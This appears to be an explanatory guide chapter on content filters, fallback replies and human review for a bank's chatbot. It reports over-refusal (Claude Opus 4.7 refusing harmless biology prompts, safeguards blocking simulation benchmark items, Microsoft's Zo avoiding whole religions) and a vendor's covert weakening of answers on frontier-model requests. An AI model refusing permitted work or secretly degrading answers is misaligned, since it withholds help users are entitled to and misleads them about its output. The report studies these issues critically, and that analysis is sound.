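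Before launch, a developer can estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt without waiting for one to appear. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws answers from a different model that produces harmful ones more often. To correct for this, an answer that is 100 times as likely from that model as from the real one counts as a hundredth of an answer. The developer needs both models' probabilities for the answers. An automated judge decides which answers are harmful, so its mistakes affect the estimate. The estimate also applies only to the prompts that someone thought to test.

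### Microsoft's defaults

A deployer that changes nothing gets the vendor's thresholds, which at Microsoft means medium severity in all four categories. These are the settings that a customer can choose for each category:

| Setting | What the filter flags | Microsoft's description |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | Approved customers only |
| Low | Low, medium and high severity | "Least restrictive" |
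| Medium (default) | Medium and high severity | None |
| High | High severity only | "Most restrictive" |

Microsoft's guide swaps the descriptions of the low and high settings; the low setting flags the most content. Elsewhere, Microsoft advises customers to start with a restrictive filter by choosing "higher severity thresholds" and to lower them later. A bank that followed this advice literally would start with the weakest active filter. Microsoft classes bullying and intimidation as medium severity, so the high setting would probably let the letter about the friend's children through. Before launch, the bank should test its settings on a few texts whose severity it knows.

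Severity is closer to the harm of a miss than to the probability that the cost model needs. For these categories, Microsoft returns a severity level and whether it filtered the text, but no probability. The bank can estimate one from its own traffic. If reviewers find that 2% of the replies marked medium for violence are unsafe under the bank's policy, then $p$ is 2% for each of them, because the label doesn't distinguish between them. The bank should review these replies if its reviewers are perfect, but block them if its reviewers release one unsafe reply in ten.

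Microsoft's settings allow a version of the two-threshold rule. Customers can see severity labels even for levels they don't block, so the bank could have Microsoft block high-severity replies automatically and write its own software to hold medium-severity replies for a reviewer. According to Microsoft, all customers can change the thresholds, but they need approval to turn a filter partly or fully off.

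The medium default is a compromise between customers with very different products, and it both blocks acceptable text and misses unsafe text. Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer that the default can block legitimate text, especially if it contains personal information, as messages from a bank's customers often do. Microsoft suggests changing the severity setting or creating a custom category for either kind of error, and also suggests a blocklist for missed content. A lower setting would not make the filter catch "it will double by spring", because none of the four categories covers investment advice. The bank would need a custom category, with a threshold based on its own costs and sample of missed replies.

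## What the user sees when an output is blocked

If the bank blocked everything its filter flags at the middle threshold, about 96% of the customers who saw a fallback response would have lost an answer that had nothing wrong with it. The bank should write its fallbacks for these ordinary customers rather than for troublemakers.

Companies have eight main kinds of fallback, which they can combine:

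| Fallback | Usual trigger | What the software does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | Any block for which the company has planned nothing better | Discards the reply and shows a stock sentence | Gives no help and often no reason |
| Change of subject | Abuse, or a topic the company avoids | Proposes another topic | Ignores what the user said |
| Second attempt | A bad draft in reply to a harmless request | Discards the draft and asks the model again, with an extra instruction | Gives the filter another chance to miss something |
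| Partial answer | A request with a safe part and a dangerous part | Has the model answer only the safe part | Reveals too much, or hides the omission |
| Crisis resources | Signs of suicide or self-harm | Shows a hotline number with the reply or instead of it | The user declines, and the bot has nothing else to offer |
| Different model | A topic that the main model handles badly, or too well | Sends the conversation to another model | The other model is weaker, or its filter blocks the request too |
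| Human agent | High stakes or repeated failure | Passes the transcript to an employee | Nobody is available |
| Ending the conversation | Persistent abuse or attempts to break the rules | Closes the chat | Abandons someone who needed help |

### One message to the bank

Suppose a customer writes, "I owe $14,000 on my cards and I keep thinking about suicide. Would my wife have to pay it?" The model drafts a short, accurate answer about inherited debt that doesn't address his suicidal thoughts. The draft contains no alarming words, but he could read it as one less reason to stay alive. A filter that evaluates his message and the draft together flags the reply.

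If the bank replied with a fixed refusal ("I'm sorry, I can't help with that"), it would be declining to discuss either his debt or his life. Offering to talk about savings accounts instead would be callous, and closing the chat would be worse.

For a second attempt, the software could add an instruction such as "The customer may be suicidal, so respond to that first." This works well if the first draft was bad luck. It is risky if the model usually gets this kind of message wrong. Let $u$ be the share of drafts that are unsafe, $r$ the filter's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate. If the software keeps trying until a draft passes, and each draft is independent of the last, the chance that the customer receives an unsafe one is

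$$\frac{u(1-r)}{u(1-r) + (1-u)(1-f)}$$

If 80% of drafts are unsafe and the filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, retrying until a draft passes gives the user a 29% chance of seeing an unsafe output. The chance falls to about 14% with a single retry, and to 8% if the bank shows a stock message after the first block. The bank should therefore limit retries and have a stock message ready.

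A partial answer could explain how to pause card payments and find free debt advice, and leave the question about his wife to a person. It would fail badly if it dealt with the debt but never mentioned suicide. Switching models helps only if the bank has tested the second model on distressed customers and found it better.

A hotline number is the obvious minimum, even though the state laws that require one for companion chatbots exempt customer service bots. But he also asked about money, and the number doesn't help with that. A human agent could deal with both, if the software passes on the transcript so he doesn't have to repeat himself. At three in the morning there may be no agent, and a promise that someone will join "shortly" could leave him waiting alone for an hour.

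The bank should probably ask whether he is safe, give him the hotline number, offer to connect him with a person, and then help with the debt.

### Early safety layers and Microsoft's Zo

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) describes a "safety layer", a classifier that checks both the user's message and the bot's reply. If it detects a problem, the user sees either a stock reply beginning "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" or a suggestion to discuss a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087. The researchers also tried to build this behaviour into the model by rewriting its training examples. One rewritten reply, which ends "How about we talk about Party City?", responds to someone who says that he hates everyone.

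A review of earlier studies suggests that the best reply to an abusive user depends on the company's aim. In one set of experiments, people preferred apologetic, emotional replies to evasion or counter-attack. In another study, evading the subject and using the user's name was the most effective way to stop users from offending again.

Evasion works much less well when the user's objection is justified. In an example from *SaFeRDialogues* (2021), someone calls a remark about women belonging in the kitchen sexist. Without a safety layer, the model defends the remark as "biological". With the layer, it suggests talking about backstroke. The layer kept the model from making a second offensive remark, but also from apologizing for the first.

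Microsoft had a similar problem with Zo, the chatbot it launched in December 2016 as Tay's successor. Zo refused to discuss the Middle East, the Quran or the Torah, whether the user's comment was positive, negative or neutral, although it would discuss Christianity. In 2018 the journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin wrote in Quartz that Zo was "politically correct to the worst possible extreme". Zo would have brushed off a Muslim or Jewish teenager who mentioned her religion, but not a Christian one. Microsoft had some reason for caution, because in a 2017 conversation about health care, Zo had told a reporter that the Quran was violent. But avoiding a whole topic to prevent offensive remarks about a group can exclude that group.

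### Safe completions

Models that learn only to comply or refuse have trouble when the purpose of a request is unclear. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3. The model fully answered a question about the electrical circuit for setting off a pyrotechnic charge when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user asked for the same information and began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance."

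The team's alternative, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, trains the model to judge whether its reply would be safe instead of guessing what the user intends. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. In the last stage of training, each reply to a safety-related prompt earns a reward

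$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is how helpful the reply is and $s$ how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a dangerous but complete answer has $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, a flat refusal has $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, and a safe overview has $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview.

One weakness of the formula is that a complete answer with a minor violation, say $s = 0.7$, would earn 0.7 and score higher than the safe overview. In a controlled experiment, the new method did slightly worse than refusal training on malicious requests for illicit help. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably mild, as one would expect from the formula.

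That experiment compared two models that differed only in their safety training, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In an automated grader's scores, safe completion improved safety on ambiguous requests and raised helpfulness on malicious ones by more than a point on a four-point scale. Part of the helpfulness gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score by definition.

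The human evaluation is more convincing. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared each pair of replies without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's more helpful in 30%. So the main benefit was more helpful replies at about the same level of safety.

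GPT-5's unsafe replies also tended to be less severe than o3's, though the two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

A bank that rents its model cannot retrain it this way, but it can choose a model that already has this training, so the filter should have fewer replies to replace. Researchers are also trying to improve refusals while a model is running. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, describes a method meant to keep the refusal and add an explanation and constructive alternatives.

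### How users react

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 480 Americans each rated eight chatbot responses. The requests looked neutral, such as one for classic jokes. The researchers told participants to imagine either a harmless reason for asking, such as compiling a humour book, or a malicious one, such as turning the jokes against a group. Each response was a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection or a partial answer.

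Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone malicious. Partial answers came next, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. Explanations and redirections ranked between partial answers and flat refusals. Ratings depended heavily on whether the response was what the participant expected, and hardly at all on the imagined motive.

However, the partial answers were deliberately vague and contained no sign of refusal, to create what Zheng and colleagues call "an illusion of compliance". People may have liked them partly because they didn't notice anything was missing. Their preference would be a poor guide for a bank, whose customer might act on an incomplete answer about her mortgage. Giving the partial answer and saying what it leaves out is safer, although the study did not test that combination.

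The participants were also role-playing, and each saw only single exchanges. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) points out that researchers have paid little attention to how often users encounter refusals, and that frequent refusals may make a system look incapable rather than careful. A customer who accepts one polite refusal may give up after the third.

Distressed users can take a refusal personally. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) draws on accounts from people who used chatbots for emotional support and received scripted messages such as "I can't continue this conversation." Some felt rejected and described having to "fight with AI to get empathy". These accounts don't show how often a refusal makes someone's condition worse, but they are a good reason not to end a chat with a suicidal customer.

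### When the user declines the hotline

Chatbots nearly always suggest outside help when a user first mentions suicide, but what they do next varies greatly. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. Each began with one of 15 clinician-written statements, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. The simulated user turned down every referral, up to ten times, and then changed the subject.

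Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending outside help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. The team tested two versions of five chatbots, and in each case the newer version persisted less. Chatbots persisted only slightly longer when the danger was greater, through about 1.3 more refusals for an intention to act than for a passive wish.

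Repeating a referral more often is not necessarily better. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the subject changed. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help, but rarely mentioned outside help again. When a user told Claude Opus 5 that he would rather keep talking to it, it answered, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." This is kind but could encourage him to rely on a chatbot instead of a person. Chatbots that stopped referring sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support.

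Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 2% asked what kept the user from getting it. Asking this is a central step in the training that prepares laypeople to help someone in a suicidal crisis. If the bank's customer says he can't face a phone call, the chatbot could offer a text service or an agent in the same chat.

Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the instructions a company would add, so a deployed product might behave differently. Nobody has shown which response leads more people to seek help. But a bank that tests only the first reply will learn very little, because all 17 chatbots would pass on that reply.

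### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers usually measure over-refusal by collecting harmless prompts that look dangerous and counting how many a model refuses. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, pooled 7,664 prompts from ten public sets, 5,914 of them from sets of harmless prompts, and sent them all to six models. The models scored close to the maximum on the classic over-refusal sets, so these older sets can barely distinguish current models.

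Models can still refuse harmless prompts on specialist subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes 12 harmless biology prompts, each sent five times, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 55 of the 60 attempts. Over the whole test, which also included more sensitive prompts, it refused 97.2%, compared with 80.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and under 1% for models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon. However, these rates can depend heavily on how the prompts are framed. One change raised the Amazon model's rate from 0.6% to 86.7%.

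Filters can also cause over-refusal. Li and Zhan found that adding several filters to one model substantially increased its refusals of harmless prompts. More recently, *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, reported that Anthropic's safeguards blocked 80% of the items for Claude Fable 5, 64% for Claude Opus 5, and about 41% for the newer Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The stated reason was nearly always "violative cyber content". The providers of the other 16 models blocked nothing. Some items may have involved realistic hacking, but their purpose was to test simulation, not to carry out an attack.

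Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which describes its safety tests, nevertheless reports very low over-refusal on topics such as user wellbeing and bias. Both results can be true because they cover different topics. A deployer therefore has to test the whole system, including filters, on the messages it expects. The bank's test set might include "How do I kill a direct debit?", "I'm drowning in bills" and "My husband died and I need to close his account."

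### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden safeguard

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it used classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. If a classifier detected one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 replied instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal" and said that it happened in under 5% of sessions. The company had deliberately made the classifiers broad so that it could launch sooner, and it admitted that they would catch harmless requests.

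For requests about building frontier language models, Fable 5 would not switch models and its safeguards would "not be visible to the user", according to the original system card, as quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic would instead weaken the answer, for example by modifying the prompt or adjusting the model's internal calculations. A researcher could therefore mistake a deliberately poor answer for Fable's best.

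Goldman's Fortune article, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), quoted Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling" and "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

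Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, or about one request in 3,300. The estimate was a weak defence because nobody could tell which requests were affected. A researcher whose experiment failed could not rule out that the safeguard had affected Fable's response.

By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. It explained, in words Willison reproduced, that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that making them robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, and Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false positives. Under the new policy, flagged requests went openly to Opus 4.8, and a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives as a result.

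The visible fallback to another model was automatic in Anthropic's apps, but developers who used the model through its API had to set it up themselves. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) logged 1,945 refusals, none of which went to another model. The paper describes this as contradicting Anthropic's documentation, though the system card says that the API blocks requests by default. In a test on rare diseases, Fable 5 gave only six scorable answers, while Opus 4.8 refused none of the questions. A bank that bought Fable 5 and didn't set up the fallback would therefore get an empty response when a message was blocked, and would have to supply its own fallback.

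Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current rules. Blocked requests about biology or frontier model development go to Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8. The app labels each answer with the model that wrote it. If users turn switching off, a block pauses the conversation instead. The app does not switch models when it blocks an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic has since extended switching to some requests sent to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

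### Whether to tell the user that a filter acted

The best argument for secrecy is that a notice helps attackers. Someone who sees a message after each blocked attempt can change a few words and try again until the notice disappears. If the system quietly gives a worse answer, an attacker may not realise that the attempt has failed. Anthropic's experience suggests that secrecy does have this advantage, since notifying users required broader classifiers, which probably produced more false positives.

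But a determined attacker can often detect a weakened answer by testing it or comparing it with another model's. An ordinary user is less likely to check, so secrecy may mislead innocent people more than attackers. Secrecy also prevents these users from rephrasing the question, asking elsewhere or reporting a mistake, so the company loses a source of information about false positives.

A company can make a filter harder to probe without hiding that it exists. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks. Some innocent users also pay, though Anthropic limits the charges to the categories with the fewest false positives. A company can also tell users that a filter blocked the output without revealing the score or the words that triggered it.

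For most products, the case for disclosure is much stronger. The bank has few secrets about its chatbot that would justify deceiving customers. But the wording matters, because "Your message violated our policy" would blame the suicidal customer for a problem with the model's draft. "I can't answer that properly here, but I don't want to leave you without help" is honest and doesn't blame him.

### Text already on the screen

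If a filter stops a streamed reply halfway, the software can leave the fragment in place and add a notice, or delete it and show a fallback message.

When a filter blocks a reply that is already partly on screen, deleting the visible text doesn't make the user forget it, and they may already have a screenshot. The deletion also looks suspicious, and a suicidal user who watches a sympathetic reply vanish may feel rejected. Leaving the partial reply on screen avoids these reactions, but the dangerous words stay visible, possibly without the qualification that would have followed.

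The share of blocked replies that contain text varies. In *GlobeBench*, only 24 of the 3,696 blocked replies contained any text. In the biomedical tests, 39 of the 305 blocked replies to one set of medical questions already contained substantial clinical reasoning.

The bank must also decide whether to keep the withdrawn text in the conversation's history. The model may build on the text if it stays, but without it the model will lack the context to answer a customer who asks, "What were you about to say?" Anthropic warns that the user's own message may also trigger the same safeguard again if it remains in the conversation, and suggests editing it, but the bank can't reasonably ask a customer to edit a message that mentions suicide.

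A simple solution is to stream most replies but hold back the whole reply whenever the prompt check finds a sensitive subject, as it would in the suicidal customer's message.

### When the fallback is the embarrassing output

If a customer mentions suicide and a bank's chatbot replies, "I can't help with that. Would you like to check your balance?", a screenshot of the exchange would look worse than most of the replies that the bank's filter blocks. The bank also couldn't use its usual excuse that nobody at the company wrote the words, because an employee wrote or approved the fallback message. A journalist or a claimant's lawyer can ask who thought it was acceptable.

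A badly chosen stock message also reaches every user who triggers it. If the filter treats every mention of death as a crisis, each widow who tries to close her husband's account will get a suicide hotline number. If the output filter also checks stock messages, a crisis message that mentions suicide may score high for self-harm, and the customer may get a flat refusal instead. The software should exempt approved stock messages from that check.

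These failures are easier to prevent than the model's own because the bank knows every stock message in advance. Before launch, its staff can read each one as a reply to a few dozen realistic customer messages, including the widow's and the suicidal customer's, and rewrite any they would be ashamed to see in a newspaper.

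## How people review flagged outputs

The bank's staff can read every stock message before launch, but they can judge the model's own replies only after the model has written them. What a reviewer can still change depends on when she sees the reply:

| Timing | What the reviewer can change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Whether the customer sees the reply | The customer has to wait |
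| After release or an automatic block | The account, the filter or the policy, and what the bank tells the customer next | The harm may already have happened |
| Random sample | The company's estimate of what its filter misses | Most of the replies are harmless |
| On appeal | A block or ban that the user disputes | Only people who complain get a review |

Reviewers should normally check a live chatbot's flagged outputs after the customer has received them. A filter decides in a second or less, but a reviewer needs perhaps two minutes per case, and a case that arrives at night may wait until morning. Few customers will wait that long for a reply. Late review can still prevent harm. For example, if a bank's chatbot tells a pensioner at ten to move her savings and a reviewer notices at noon, someone at the bank can phone her before she does it.

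Review before release suits content that can wait, such as an email that a chatbot drafts for the next day, and material so dangerous that a delay would do much less harm than a mistake. OpenAI, for example, temporarily removes uploads that may show child sexual abuse. The bank would probably combine automatic blocks with same-day review, regular random sampling and a button for disputing a block.

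### From the flag to the decision

A review queue usually mixes flags from filters, reports from users and suspicious patterns across whole accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists among the ways the company finds cases. According to Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, people at the company review some cases to audit its automated systems and others because they are close calls.

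On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, software scores possible abuse before anyone reads it. Microsoft says the score depends on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) raise the score. Microsoft also gives deployers a tool that helps them find potentially abusive people among their own users, which Qiyang (2024) announced in *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service*.

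A ranking like this is good at finding repeat abusers, but the bank should put urgent cases first. The customer who mentioned suicide once, in a question about his debts, shows no pattern of abuse. The bank should still put his case near the top, ahead of a week-old insult, because a reviewer who acts quickly could still help him.

The first reviewer may be a language model. At Microsoft, a model checks a sample of the flagged prompts and completions by default. A person may step in if the model isn't confident enough about a complicated case, or if the automated system is unavailable. Microsoft's documentation has mentioned AI review since November 2024, according to its change log.

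Reviewers need to see more than the flagged sentence. OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at relevant behaviour over time. For some risks, Anthropic has software summarise individual interactions and then analyse the summaries for signs of a problem with the account. The company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls this hierarchical summarisation. It can reveal, for example, a campaign of fake political posts even when each post looks ordinary.

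Context also helps a reviewer decide who caused the problem. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, propose two labels for each conversation, one for harmful intent and one for harmful content. The letter that mentioned the friend's children has harmful content but no harmful intent, because the customer had asked for a polite reminder. If he had asked for a threat and the model had refused, the labels would be reversed. With both labels, the bank can fix its model in the first case and consider the customer's account in the second.

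OpenAI's reviewers can find a violation, judge that the user may carry out an act of violence, ask for a more detailed review, or dismiss the case. If they ban a user, the company may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Microsoft's decisions concern the business that rents the model. Microsoft emails the business about confirmed abuse and normally lets it explain or fix the problem, but can suspend access if the abuse is severe or continues. The bank could lose its chatbot because of what its customers type, so it has a reason to review their conversations before Microsoft does.

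Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation at OpenAI. Investigators use structured criteria, get help from mental health and behavioural experts, and in the gravest cases may contact the police. A small company can't copy all of this, but it can require a second reviewer for its worst categories. Suppose each reviewer releases 10% of unsafe replies and blocks 5% of acceptable ones. If a reply goes out only when both approve it, and their errors are independent, they release

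$$0.10 \times 0.10 = 1\%$$

of the unsafe replies and block $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$ of the acceptable ones. The real improvement would be smaller, since a reply that fools one reviewer is more likely to fool another. Double review also costs twice as much, so it makes sense for threats and self-harm but not for swearing.

Companies then use reviewers' decisions to adjust the filter, the model or the policy. Human raters periodically check the output of OpenAI's classifiers, according to the company's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024. Anthropic may use flagged consumer chats to improve its safety models, according to its guidance for users, *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. When the problem is in the main model, Anthropic can change what it rewards in training or edit the model's standing instructions.

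Berlin and Swanda refine the policy by looking for conversations on which AI models disagree after reading the same rules. They trace each disagreement to a passage in the rules and have an AI draft a correction, which a person accepts or rejects. A series of narrow edits to their harassment policy raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.47 to 0.65. The bank could do the same with disagreements between its reviewers if they record which rule they applied, not just "unsafe".

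### How often reviewers agree

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with a statistic called alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how much the raters actually disagree and $D_e$ is how much they would disagree if they assigned the same labels at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for judgements of chatbot safety and 0.27 for judgements of toxic text.

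Those values are very low. If 20% of all labels were "unsafe", two labels picked at random would differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). With an alpha of 0.24, two people judging the same reply would still differ about 24% of the time.

Reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether an output is unsafe. *SimBench* (2025) describes a collection of 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, with safety ratings from 173 people in the United States and India. In one, the user says he is fine, and the bot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." One rater might find this considerate, and another might think it pushes away someone who needs to talk. Raters judged whether the reply seemed unsafe for any reason, so both answers are legitimate.

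Differences between groups explain only part of the disagreement among raters. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement*, a rater's background, especially age, strongly predicted toxicity judgements but only weakly predicted safety judgements. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compares agreement within and across groups for AI-generated images. Millennial men agreed with each other slightly more than with everyone else (0.261 against 0.246), while Generation X men agreed with each other slightly less (0.235 against 0.239). In both cases, disagreement within the group was far larger than the difference between the group and everyone else.

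A mixed team of reviewers is useful to a bank, because someone who has been the target of a coded insult is more likely to recognise it. But hiring one reviewer from each group can't settle what counts as offensive, so someone with authority has to decide the contested cases and write the decisions down.

A written policy should produce more agreement than a request for personal opinions, and in Berlin and Swanda's test it did for some categories. Human annotators labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, using detailed policies. The harassment policy alone ran to more than 300 lines. Three AI models read the same policies. The table gives the share of conversations on which each trio failed to agree unanimously about the user's intent:

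| Category | Three people | Three AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The low figures for hate speech are probably partly due to the material. HarmBench has no hate speech category, so reviewers must have found it easy to answer no for most conversations. Non-violent crime is a better test. The category ranges from copyright infringement to making drugs, and the three human reviewers disagreed on almost a third of the conversations.

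Berlin and Swanda also examined the 91 cases in which most annotators disagreed with most models. The annotators often filed a conversation under a related category, such as financial harm, without also marking it as crime. They also flagged text that merely looked alarming, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the policy's conditions. Simple filters that react to words make a similar mistake. Shorter policies and separate yes-or-no questions might reduce both kinds of annotator error, though Berlin and Swanda didn't test this.

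### Deference to the filter

A reviewer who sees the filter's verdict first may simply accept it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, some of whom saw labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster, and shifted their labels strongly towards the model's.

This can make a filter look much better than it is. When the researchers graded the model against the assisted labels, its F1 score in some categories was up to 0.56 higher than when they used labels from unassisted people. The bank should therefore hide the filter's score from reviewers whenever it uses their decisions to measure the filter.

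Professional reviewers may be less likely than these paid online annotators to trust the machine too much. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which moderators relied too much on algorithms' suggestions. But nine of the studies that *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected from several fields found excessive trust in the machine, and four did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and a reason to finish quickly.

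Reviewers at the bank may be more likely to make the opposite error and approve unsafe replies. At the middle threshold, a reviewer sees about 22 harmless replies for every unsafe one, and after a morning of false alarms she may start approving everything. Airport screeners have a similar problem because almost no bags contain weapons, so some scanners insert fake images of weapons to keep them alert. The bank could add a few known unsafe replies to the queue, which would also show how many each reviewer misses.

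Explanations from the machine help reviewers a little. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), professional moderators judged posts from a social platform. When an explanation highlighted the harmful words and gave the reason, experienced moderators took 1.34 seconds less per post and were just as accurate. Generic explanations were much less useful, and most moderators said they read them only when in doubt or never. Saving 1.34 seconds on each of the bank's 10,445 monthly flags would free less than four hours out of 348. Chatbot conversations are longer than most posts, so the saving per case might be larger, but explanations won't solve the bank's staffing problem.

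### AI models as reviewers

Unanimous AI reviewers can all be wrong, since models trained on similar text may share a blind spot. This matters to a company with a long queue, for which the unanimity of the three AI models in Berlin and Swanda's test is attractive. Both researchers also work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. A model must also be able to follow the policy's exceptions. GPT-5.4 Nano, one of OpenAI's smaller models, reacted to harmful keywords and skipped the exclusions that came after them. In 93% of its disagreements with Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4.6, it had flagged too much.

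Large models still disagreed on some real conversations with ChatGPT. In a sample checked by hand, most of these cases were ambiguous. Common examples were role-play about real people and slurs in educational material. Each model cited a different real rule. A person could settle such a case only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which is a choice for the company to make.

Partial answers may be particularly hard for an automated judge to classify. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compares automated labels with one person's judgement of 105 replies. The labels matched on 35 of the 38 replies that the person classed as compliance and 18 of the 21 classed as refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 classed as "safe help", presumably replies that assist the user without giving anything dangerous. With only one human rater, there is no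 way to tell which label was right when the two differed. But safe-completion training encourages this kind of reply, so a bank would need to test an AI reviewer on such replies before relying on it.

Many companies still rely heavily on people. X automatically handled only 0.25% of the posts flagged for hate speech, according to its 2024 figures cited in *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of how to protect moderators. Microsoft's approach, in which an AI model reviews first and a person handles the doubtful cases, is probably the most practical for a large service. But it leaves people with the cases on which they are most likely to disagree with each other.

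### Harm to the reviewers

People have to read the worst text to train or check a filter. In January 2023, TIME reported that workers in Kenya had labelled text for OpenAI through an outsourcing firm, Sama. From late 2021, they read descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide to help train a filter to recognise such content. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though Sama put the number at 70. All four workers TIME interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally.

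OpenAI replied that classifying harmful material was necessary to make its tools safer. It said it had understood that Sama offered counselling, limited workers' exposure and let them decline tasks without a penalty. Sama said that the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs. OpenAI's argument is a reasonable case for having people do the work, since a working filter spares many users from seeing harmful material, but it doesn't justify the pay or the pace.

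Moderators on social networks have taken similar complaints to court. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, former Facebook moderators who had also worked for Sama sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. In late 2024 their lawyers filed reports from doctors who had diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. The doctors examined people who were already suing, so the reports can't show how common the disorder is among moderators, but they are strong evidence that the job can cause serious harm.

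*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that treating moderators mainly as victims led companies to automate their work instead of improving working conditions or making better use of their expertise. Inaccurate automation can make the job worse, because moderators have to clear its false flags. A filter that catches obvious violations and sends the subtle ones to moderators would use their time better.

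Companies can also soften what reviewers see. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, two researchers at Google, found in 2019 that showing violent images in greyscale reduced their emotional impact on reviewers. The *HateBuffer* study applies a similar idea to text by modifying the hate speech that moderators read. But close cases in text often depend on the exact words, so reviewers need a way to see the original.

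About 96% of the messages flagged for the bank's reviewers are harmless, so they would have an easier job than the workers in Kenya, and boredom would be a bigger daily problem than horror. But some of the remaining messages will come from customers who want to die, so the bank should give its reviewers decent pay, counselling, and the right to skip a case or stop for the day.

### Who may read a private chat

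People tell chatbots about debts, illnesses and affairs that they would not mention to a bank clerk. A customer who learns that an employee may read their messages could reasonably feel betrayed or stop asking for help. The best argument for human review is that someone has to correct the filter's mistakes, including those that make users lose their accounts, and that a company can limit review to a few people and a few chats.

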